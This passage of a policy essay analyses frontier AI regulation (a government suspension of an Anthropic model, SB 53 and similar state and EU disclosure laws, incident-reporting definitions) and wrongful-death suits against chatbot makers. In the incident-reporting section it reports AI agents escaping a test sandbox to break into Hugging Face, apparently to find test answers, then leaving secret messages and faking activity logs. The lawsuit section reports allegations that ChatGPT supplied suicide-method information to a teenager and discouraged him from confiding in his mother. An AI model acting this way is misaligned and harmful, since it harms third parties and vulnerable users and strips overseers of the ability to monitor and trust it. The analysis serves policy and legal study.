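In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the result a "licensing system in disguise". Companies can decline the voluntary tests, but they now have reason to expect retaliation if they do. Londoño also dislikes FDA-style approval, but argues that under a formal system regulators would at least have to decide on technical grounds, publish their reasons and allow appeals. Anthropic instead had to negotiate privately over an unpublished standard.

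The comparison with the FDA supports much of this criticism. A drug company at least learns why the FDA rejected its drug and can ask for a hearing. Anthropic could have gone to court, but a lawsuit is a poor substitute for an appeal when the order takes effect within hours. A customer did sue, but only a week before the government lifted the controls.

Without a published standard, outsiders also can't easily tell whether the government treated Anthropic fairly. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow certain military uses of its models. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports a White House official's statement that the Pentagon dispute was unrelated to the suspension. If the government stated a threshold,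 outsiders could check that claim by applying the same test to a rival's model.

The government also put some pressure on Anthropic's rival OpenAI, asking it to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. This weakens the suspicion that officials cared only about Anthropic, but it strengthens Londoño's argument that a licensing system had appeared without a law to create it.

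Anthropic objected to the process. It said in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and two days earlier its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing. Several bills in Congress would give such decisions a basis in statute.

There is a good case for acting fast on thin evidence. Attackers could use a serious jailbreak within hours, and nobody can undo a theft of military secrets or a shutdown of a hospital's computers, whereas a developer can restore a hosted model in a day. Suppose a week's suspension costs $500 million and a jailbreak that unlocked Mythos's full abilities would do $50 billion of damage in that week. Suspension is then worthwhile if the jailbreak has more than a 1% chance of being that serious. On June 12, officials who had just heard from the NSA and several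 companies could reasonably have put the chance above 1%.

The same reasoning limits how long the suspension should have lasted. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, but officials could have checked the jailbreak against harder tasks and other models within days. If those tests brought the probability below 1%, each further day of suspension would have done more harm than it prevented. That harm included lost protection, because the order took Mythos away from organisations that were using it to find and repair their own flaws.

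A narrower order might have been enough. When California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways, it identified a particular fault and let the cars keep driving on city streets. The Commerce Department could have left Fable available and required Anthropic to block only the behaviour in Amazon's report, which is roughly what the new classifier does. Sacks says that the government did offer Anthropic the chance to fix the problem. Sources close to the company say that it never refused to fix anything, and that in the first call the government gave no details and only demanded that the model be taken down. If Sacks is right, Anthropic turned down a milder remedy and bears some of the blame for the shutdown. A written request with the evidence attached would have settled whether Anthropic was given that chance.

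## State and European disclosure laws for frontier models

The US government learned of the Fable jailbreak because Amazon and other companies told officials about it without being legally required to. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws that require developers to provide safety information routinely. None of these laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model or gives injured people a new right to damages. The EU covers damages in separate product liability rules.

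A legislature that can't yet tell how dangerous frontier models are may want more information before it chooses between approval and liability. Suppose an approval system would cost $4 billion a year and would prevent $20 billion of harm a year if a feared risk is real, but none if it isn't. Approval is worthwhile only if the chance that the risk is real exceeds 20%. Legislators who put the chance at 10% should not require approval yet, but a reporting duty costing $50 million a year could still make sense. If the reports revealed that the risk was real, the legislature could require approval and gain a net $16 billion a year. The reporting duty would pay for itself if the reports had more than about a 3% chance of revealing the risk in time, given that it is real, since 3% of 10% of $16 billion is roughly $50 million.

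However, if legislators put the chance at 30%, approval would already be worth $2 billion a year on average, so spending a year on reports alone would lose that much.

### How much evidence to wait for

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating makes the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to reveal. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the fault but never published a report on what caused it. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, and a dangerous system can work well until it fails.

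Casper and colleagues compare a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI bill with earlier statements about tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. The letter's wording is strikingly similar. But by 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doubters were dismissing strong evidence. Nobody had comparable evidence of catastrophic harm from AI in 2024. The examples show that a call for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, but some such calls are sincere and correct.

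Casper and colleagues quote several arguments for waiting. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate against. The investor Martin Casado wants regulators to first establish how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Seventeen academics, led by Rishi Bommasani, argue that highly committal policies should meet a high standard of evidence. This last argument seems the most persuasive, because a legislature that guesses wrong may block useful products for years and still miss the real danger.

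Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it, much as a ban on a food ingredient differs from a requirement to print nutrition facts. They accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt the second kind of rule, which produces evidence. They list 15 such measures, including model registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted 14 of them at least in part, while the United States had adopted only one, a government AI institute.

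Fear of lawsuits left gaps in cyber insurers' files, and a duty to keep records would also counter that fear. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers commonly advise employees not to put dangers in writing.

Casper and colleagues also worry that AI companies influence the research regulators rely on. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined one possible channel, 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Companies do not seem to be overwhelming regulators with studies, at least in public comments. The study did not cover private lobbying, and counting citations can't show which test results a company has withheld.

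The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put New York's disclosure law on a list of the ten worst state AI measures and complained of "mountains of paperwork". Casper and colleagues consider such costs negligible compared with the risks. That is plausible for a few very large developers, but less so if many states adopt different forms and definitions. A harder problem is that neither side specifies what finding would justify moving from disclosure to approval.

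### How California moved from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, in 2024. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, it would have required developers to determine whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, to be able to shut them down, and to hire outside auditors every year. It also had liability provisions.

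Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. According to a California Legislature analysis, he objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, and he wanted rules informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a group of experts, who recommended an approach they called "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It put much of that approach into law but left out the vetoed bill's audits, shutdown requirement and liability provisions.

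New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this bar. In February 2026, Phillips-Robins and Singer described the remaining differences between the New York and California laws as minor but meaningful in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*.

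### What the three states require

The laws of all three states apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires both public and confidential disclosure. Its heaviest duties apply only to "large" developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

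| Duty under SB 53 | What the developer must do | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | If large, publish how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and follow what it has published | The public |
| Release report | Describe each new model and, if large, summarise the risk assessments | The public |
| Incident report | Report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | State officials (an appropriate authority in the 24-hour case) |
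| Internal-use summary | If large, summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models in-house, normally every three months | State officials |
| Whistleblower protection | Not retaliate against covered employees who report serious dangers and, if large, provide an anonymous channel | Managers or officials |

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A developer has to disclose how it manages such risks, but it can choose the tests and the thresholds. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the content of the disclosures.

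The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people the whistleblower protection covers. It now applies mainly to employees whose job is to manage these risks, so an engineer who happens to notice a problem may have no protection.

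New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to receive the reports and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It has no whistleblower section of its own.

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely modelled on the other two. The whistleblower rules begin in January 2027 and the framework duties in January 2028. The law's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party, also starting in 2028. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that no other US jurisdiction requires such an audit.

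*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The argument is reasonable, since a statute that named the best biology test of 2025 would already be out of date. But flexible rules also give officials no fixed standard for judging a developer's answers.

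### The European duties

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk, a threshold one-tenth of the American one. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

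A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 details how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the European market, but they do not have to wait for approval. Most of this material goes only to the regulator, whereas California requires developers to publish both their frameworks and a report on each new model.

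The EU also has stronger powers to check what it receives. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum EU fine would be about $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Suppose that reporting an embarrassing incident would cost this company $20 million in lost business. Concealing it would still be more profitable than reporting it under a $1 million fine, even if the state were certain to find out. A $300 million fine would make concealment unprofitable if the chance of discovery were above about 7%. Some companies will report anyway to protect their reputations, but legislatures need penalties for those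 that would not.

### Which near misses count

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents taking an internal hacking test had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were apparently looking for the answers to the test. The break-in was plainly relevant to public safety, but probably none of the state laws required anyone to report it.

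Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the three states use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside an evaluation designed to produce it and demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

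Arnold and Llerena think the first of these conditions was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law excludes this kind of safety evaluation altogether. The statute's wording supports Arnold and Llerena's reading. But they doubt that a break-in with no injuries and limited financial damage demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. It was also unclear in July whether the agents had deceived OpenAI at all.

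A state emergency official told legislators on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". Later that month, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This is much better evidence of deception than was public when the official spoke. The condition about catastrophic risk would still be disputed, but the sequence of events supports Arnold and Llerena's main complaint that a developer may need a full investigation to learn whether it must file even a short report.

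SB 1047 had a wider definition, which covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of mass harm even if no one was hurt, such as a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Wiener says it would have covered the break-in. The EU definition includes a single death, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice adds a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The table applies the definitions to four hypothetical events.

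| Event | SB 1047 (vetoed) | The three state laws | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the files that make up a model, and nobody is hurt | Probably reportable | Not reportable | Reportable within 5 days |
| Agents break into another company's servers during a hacking test | Probably reportable | Probably not reportable | Probably reportable within 5 days, if the breach is serious |
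| A model hides its activity from its developer's monitors but does no other harm | Probably reportable | Reportable only if it demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe | Probably not reportable |
| A user dies after following a model's medical advice | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable within 10 days |

It is less clear how the EU rules apply to a model still in testing, because the Act regulates models that companies put on the European market. None of the existing definitions covers every near miss. The state laws at least treat deception as a warning sign even when no one is injured, while the EU rules would give officials a much better record of ordinary harm.

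A wider definition would also produce more false alarms. Arnold and Llerena propose matching the reporting burden to the event. Developers would file brief notices for a broad range of surprising behaviour or security failures, and detailed reports for the few that officials want to pursue. They could send less urgent notices periodically, so that their staff could deal with an emergency first. Regulators could ignore unimportant notices, so this seems better than one high threshold, which could keep them from learning about events they would want to investigate.

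### What the first year has produced

The public disclosures under SB 53 already let outsiders do some checking, by comparing what a developer promised in its framework with what it reported when it released a model. Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The group alleged that OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity risk but had not applied the safeguards against misbehaviour that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, and that the wording was ambiguous. Without the published framework, the group would have had no promise to cite, but OpenAI was able to use the ambiguous wording in its defence.

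Outsiders know much less about the confidential reports. People cannot obtain them through public records requests, and even the versions that legislators and the governor see may omit what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that anonymises and combines the incidents, according to another California Legislature analysis. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the committee that held the August hearing, said there that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

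An incident report also need only give the date, the nature of the incident and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Arnold and Llerena list what a regulator would want to know about the Hugging Face break-in, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether there had been earlier warnings.

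Few reports, or none, would be hard to interpret. Suppose developers have 40 serious containment failures a year, 5% of them meet the legal definition, and developers report half of those. The state would receive an average of one report a year, with a 37% chance of receiving none in a given year. A year without reports could mean that the models were safe, that the definition was too narrow, or that developers were hiding incidents.

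In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study published in November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad rules and acting late may leave people exposed. They defend the law as a first step, but say that after a year it is still unsettled which companies it should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident information. They also want California to build its capacity for independent evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

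### Which decisions the evidence can support

Published frameworks are most useful for holding developers to their commitments. The attorney general can penalise a large developer that ignores its own framework, and a negligence plaintiff could cite the framework as evidence of precautions the developer considered reasonable. Incident reports are exempt from records requests to the state, but that exemption does not by itself stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's underlying records in discovery.

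The disclosed information is a much weaker basis for approving or refusing a particular model, because developers choose the tests, run many of them and write the summaries. Officials could still use the reports to learn which tests exist and where developers disagree, which would help them write an approval standard later. To estimate how often things go wrong, they would also need figures on how much the models are used, as with driverless cars.

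Akerman, a law firm, compares the Illinois law to securities law, under which companies disclose information and the public judges it. But investors get accounts that an outside auditor has checked, and they can sell their shares if they dislike the risk. The likely victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model, and they have no similar way to get out of the risk.

California has no equivalent of the outside auditor. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Voluntary access is a poor substitute for an outside audit. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only because OpenAI let them, and Mission Local reports that they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's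 safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. OpenAI also limited them to 18 days of activity in June and July, although it had noticed irregularities in May.

The Illinois audits will improve on this, but they also give developers a reason to promise less, unless customers or officials notice and object. Auditors will check whether each developer followed the framework it wrote, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A developer that promised to test for ten dangers and tested for nine would fail its audit, while one that promised to test for three and did so would pass.

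Newsom's administration has now proposed to close both gaps. In September 2026 he ordered agencies to develop new AI safety plans (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November the state recommended baseline standards that it would set itself, independent testing throughout a model's development and use, broader incident reporting, and power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations go well beyond disclosure and would restore much of what Newsom vetoed in 2024. He has also signed two laws that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state register of AI auditors.

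The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and attacked outside systems. Newsom said the case for SB 1047 lacked this kind of evidence. SB 53 did not supply it, and the public learned of the incidents mainly from the companies' own announcements, outside investigators and the press. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has since asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

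Wiener and other supporters of SB 1047 consider the veto a mistake, and a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have put state policy about two years ahead. The bill would probably have led to an official report of the break-in and outside audits of OpenAI's safety practices. It is more doubtful that it would have prevented the break-in, because an annual audit could easily have missed the software flaw the agents used to escape.

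## Lawsuits over deaths and injuries linked to chatbots

The three states' disclosure laws target catastrophes, and they probably don't require a developer to report that a user died by suicide after months of conversations with its chatbot. The public has learned of such deaths largely because families sued. The families rely on ordinary tort law, so they have to prove what happened in private conversations, often with records the company holds.

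### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. For most of a year he had used Character.AI, an app on which people talk to AI characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which ran the app, in federal court. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which she accused of helping to develop the technology. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the complaint alleged that the app misrepresented itself as a real person and even a lover. It also alleged that Sewell's mental health declined severely soon after he began using the app.

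The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. Judge Anne Conway refused on May 21, 2025, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She let the product liability claims continue but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, Futurism reported. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim, so nobody had yet tested Garcia's evidence.

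Strict liability for defects generally covers products, not services or ideas. Conway held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check would count as a defect, but a character's opinion about death would not. The distinction is hard to apply because a chatbot's design affects users mainly through the words it produces.

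Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage", according to a news report on the First Amendment website of MTSU, a university in Tennessee. She left the question open for later in the case, but let the company assert its users' right to receive that output and allowed claims against Google to proceed. The free-speech group FIRE, in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, objects that her analysis was cursory and that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. A novel containing the same words would probably be protected, but a novel doesn't adapt its words to one reader for months.

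No appeals court has answered the question, because defendants have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. In January 2026 Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character.AI and Google on undisclosed terms. Conway's ruling therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary view, and it doesn't bind the California courts hearing most of the suits against OpenAI.

### Raine v. OpenAI

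Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents searched his devices and found thousands of messages between him and ChatGPT. In August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), alleges that Adam began by asking ChatGPT for help with schoolwork and within months was telling it about suicidal thoughts. It also alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his mother.

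To show that OpenAI could have detected the danger, the family's lawyers cite scores from the company's moderation system, which checks messages for signs of self-harm. The complaint alleges that the system flagged 377 of Adam's messages, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone, and the system scored the last image he sent as no risk at all. The family filed the complaint before any court-ordered disclosure, so their lawyers may have obtained these scores by running his messages through the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to software developers. If so, the scores are good evidence of what OpenAI could have detected, but not of what it recorded at the time or what its employees saw.

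The Raines also blame the design of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It remembered personal details by default, spoke as if it had feelings and tended to flatter. OpenAI instructed it to refuse requests about self-harm but also to assume that users had good intentions. The family contrasts this with ChatGPT's outright refusal to supply the text of a copyrighted book. OpenAI could therefore make the model refuse, but recognising a request for a book is easier than judging when to cut off a distressed person. Cutting off the conversation might also leave that person alone. The family's other suggestions, such as notifying parents or directing users to human help, avoid that problem.

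Pre-release evidence can mislead. GPT-4o scored 100% at handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent it one message at a time, but 73.5% when they used longer conversations. OpenAI reported the lower score only in August 2025, alongside a newer model. The later test was also harder in other ways, so the length of the conversations may not explain the whole drop. Even so, a developer that builds a model for long conversations has an obvious reason to test it in them. In a negligence case, Adam's family would still have to show that OpenAI knew or should have known about the weakness before he died.

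The complaint says Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google event, which squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. This allegation relies on press reports and public statements by former OpenAI employees. Internal emails and test schedules could confirm or refute it.

OpenAI answered the Raine family's complaint in November 2025. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). TechSpot reported that OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product. OpenAI also said that its terms prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm and that his suicidal thoughts had begun before he used it, according to PC Gamer.

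The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the Raines' case with 11 other suits in February 2026 and paused them all until a coordinating judge was assigned. The Raines had opposed coordination, while OpenAI had supported it. By December there were 33 coordinated suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product.

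### What the families have to prove

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes such cases as applying traditional product liability theories to a new technology. Plaintiffs must prove the same elements as in a suit over a faulty ladder, but with different evidence.

| Element | What the family must show | Main evidence | What defendants answer |
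|---|---|---|---|
| Duty (in negligence) | The company owed users reasonable care against this kind of harm | Safety policies, internal warnings, earlier complaints | Nobody could have foreseen the harm |
| Breach or defect | The company was careless, or the design or warnings were unsafe | Design documents, test results, expert testimony about safer designs | ChatGPT is a service, and it urged the user to get help |
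| Cause | The fault was a substantial factor in the harm | Chat logs, medical records, psychiatric testimony | Earlier illness, medication, misuse |
| Damage | Death, injury or another loss that the law compensates | Death certificates, medical and financial records | Rarely disputed when the user has died |

Harm is harder to prove when the user is still alive. Of the seven sets of plaintiffs who asked the California court to coordinate the cases, four had lost a relative and three were suing over harm to themselves. A person who says a chatbot reinforced a delusion needs medical evidence of the injury, and perhaps records of lost work.

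The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product affects which evidence the families need. OpenAI calls it a "software based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the court agrees, the families will probably have to rely on negligence and prove that OpenAI was careless, so its internal warnings and launch decisions would be central evidence. If ChatGPT is a product, they can win by proving that its design was defective, even if OpenAI took reasonable care.

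California also has an unusual rule on the burden of proof for defective designs. A family can argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Alternatively, it can prove that the design caused the injury, and the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The Raines argue both. Under the second test, OpenAI would need evidence of how many people GPT-4o had helped, including people in crisis, which it could collect much more easily than any family could. That evidence could also ease the Supreme Court's concern in *Riegel* that juries don't see the patients who benefited from a product.

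OpenAI's argument that it could not have foreseen the misuse seems weak in Adam's case. A company that runs a detector for self-harm has foreseen that some users will discuss it. The terms of use give OpenAI little further defense, since a 16-year-old in distress is unlikely to have read them, and the law generally lets minors get out of contracts. A jury could still assign part of the fault to the user and reduce the award.

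### Proving cause when the user was already at risk

In California, a cause is a "substantial factor" if it contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way. It doesn't have to be the only cause, so a company can be liable for contributing to the death of someone who was already vulnerable. But if the person would have died anyway, in the same way and at the same time, the company's conduct usually doesn't count as a cause.

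The Raine family's own complaint quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI also says he told the chatbot that a higher dose of a medication had worsened his depression, according to *OpenAI says teen violated TOS using ChatGPT to plan his suicide*. The drug carries a warning about suicidal thoughts in adolescents. The family can reply that he had lived with those thoughts for about five years, and that every attempt described in the complaint came after he began discussing suicide with ChatGPT. That timing supports their case, but a worsening illness could have caused both the attempts and his increasing use of the chatbot.

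Counting messages doesn't settle the question either. According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did, while OpenAI counts more than 100 referrals to help. Both figures can be right, and some of the 1,275 mentions may have been part of the referrals. The order of the messages is a better guide, including whether ChatGPT raised a method before Adam asked about it and what he did after each reply. In a later suit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, his father says the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*. The allegation that ChatGPT raised existential ideas unprompted is more useful, because the transcript can confirm or disprove it.

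Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, wants courts to treat the chat log as the primary evidence and look for where the conversation departed from anything the user had authorised. One of Yao's examples, based partly on the Garcia filings, is a companion chatbot that drifts toward encouraging self-harm without being instructed to. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility between user and developer, but it is less helpful in deciding whether a death would have happened anyway, because no log records what the user would have done without the chatbot.

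Population statistics can't fill that gap. The plaintiffs' lawyers cite 67.7 million weekly ChatGPT users in the United States in August 2025. At the national suicide rate of roughly 14 per 100,000 people a year, about 9,500 of those users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect, so a few dozen lawsuits can't show whether it raises or lowers the rate. If ChatGPT raised the rate by 5%, it would cause about 475 extra deaths a year, but under the probability-of-causation formula, the chance that it caused any given user's suicide would be only about 1 in 21. No family could win on that figure alone, so each needs evidence from its own case.

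Expert witnesses have to show both that chatbots can cause the kind of harm alleged and that a chatbot caused it in the particular case. In their request for coordination, the lawyers assert that chatbots like ChatGPT can cause psychosis, a claim about general causation that OpenAI can challenge. Researchers can't ethically assign vulnerable teenagers to a chatbot they suspect is harmful, so experts will rely mostly on observational studies, clinical cases and research on how people become attached to software. The suits against social media companies are a useful precedent. In 2025 a Los Angeles judge allowed most of the disputed expert testimony on harm to young users, provided that it concerned the platforms' design and not the content other people had posted, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025).

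A register of AI incidents needs much less proof than a court because it doesn't decide who should pay. OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025), an entry in one such register, counts Adam's death as an AI incident even though OpenAI denies causing it. That standard is appropriate for finding patterns worth investigating, but a court that used it would hold companies liable on an allegation alone.

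Causation is less direct when a user harms somebody else. In one of the coordinated California cases, a bank acting for a woman's estate is suing over her killing by her son, a ChatGPT user. In Florida, a woman is suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Courts often treat another person's crime as breaking the chain of causation unless it was foreseeable. The logs therefore matter here too, since a user who described a target and a date gave much more warning than one who asked how a gun works.

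### What discovery brings out, and how slowly

No disclosure law covered frontier models when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so discovery can give plaintiffs records that no regulator had, such as the moderation scores recorded at the time, the arguments over the launch date and any experiments on what kept users talking. Plaintiffs can also learn which safeguards OpenAI considered and rejected.

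Families need some of this evidence to know that they have a case. The Raines found Adam's messages because they could open his devices. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that she had not been allowed to see her son's final messages because the company called them confidential trade secrets. The San Francisco Focal reported that Mathias Habib's family waited three months for information while the Lebanese police examined his devices. Parents who never see the logs may not suspect the chatbot, and their cases will be missing from any count based on lawsuits.

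Discovery also exposes the family's private life. OpenAI can ask for medical records, school records and testimony about life at home, because its defence includes other possible causes of Adam's death. It filed his full transcripts under seal, which is reasonable for a dead teenager's private messages but prevents outside researchers from checking which side's excerpts are fairer.

These lawsuits move slowly. Garcia's case ended without a trial after about 15 months, and the Raines' case has already lasted longer. The order that joined the California cases barred the parties from asking the court to settle discovery disputes until a coordinating judge took over, although they still had to try to resolve existing disputes themselves. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect to go through terabytes of data and question many witnesses. In July 2026 they told the court that the number of suits could soon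 reach 50 or more, according to Swift (2026) in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. Swift expected the litigation to take years. The federal suits against social media companies were joined in 2022, and the first trials were not expected until the summer of 2026, according to *California Cases to Watch in 2026*.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so experts who want to test how the model would have replied to different messages will need a preserved copy, with the settings and memory that Adam's account had. Lawsuits may still have improved safety long before any verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. Publicity and pressure from officials probably contributed to these changes too.

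Joining the cases saves the court from hearing the same witnesses dozens of times and lets families share the cost of experts. But it delayed the case of the Raines, who had sued first, and means one ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product could decide much of the litigation.

### Why the evidence may never become public

Most civil cases settle, and a company facing many similar suits has particular reason to settle the early ones. Suppose a family has a 40% chance of winning $10 million, and a trial would cost each side $1 million. On average, the family would gain $3 million from a trial and the company would lose $5 million, so both would be better off with a settlement between those amounts. Now suppose that losing would also raise what the company pays in each of 32 other suits by $500,000. That adds 40% of $16 million, or $6.4 million, to the company's expected cost of a trial. The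 company should then be willing to pay up to $11.4 million to settle, which is more than the family could win in court.

This leaves out what the company would save elsewhere by winning, so a confident defendant may prefer a trial. A company with damaging documents gains the most from settling. Verdicts may therefore come disproportionately from cases where the evidence against the company was weak or disputed.

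The Garcia settlement kept the payment amounts secret, and no jury decided whether the app caused Sewell's death. Other developers can't learn from it which design was at fault, and insurers can't use it to estimate the payout for such a death. The families can hardly be blamed for accepting, since they avoided a trial about their children's last months and the risk of ending up with nothing. If the public needs the evidence, it would be fairer to require companies to report safety findings to a regulator than to expect bereaved parents to refuse a settlement.

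### The suits by nine states

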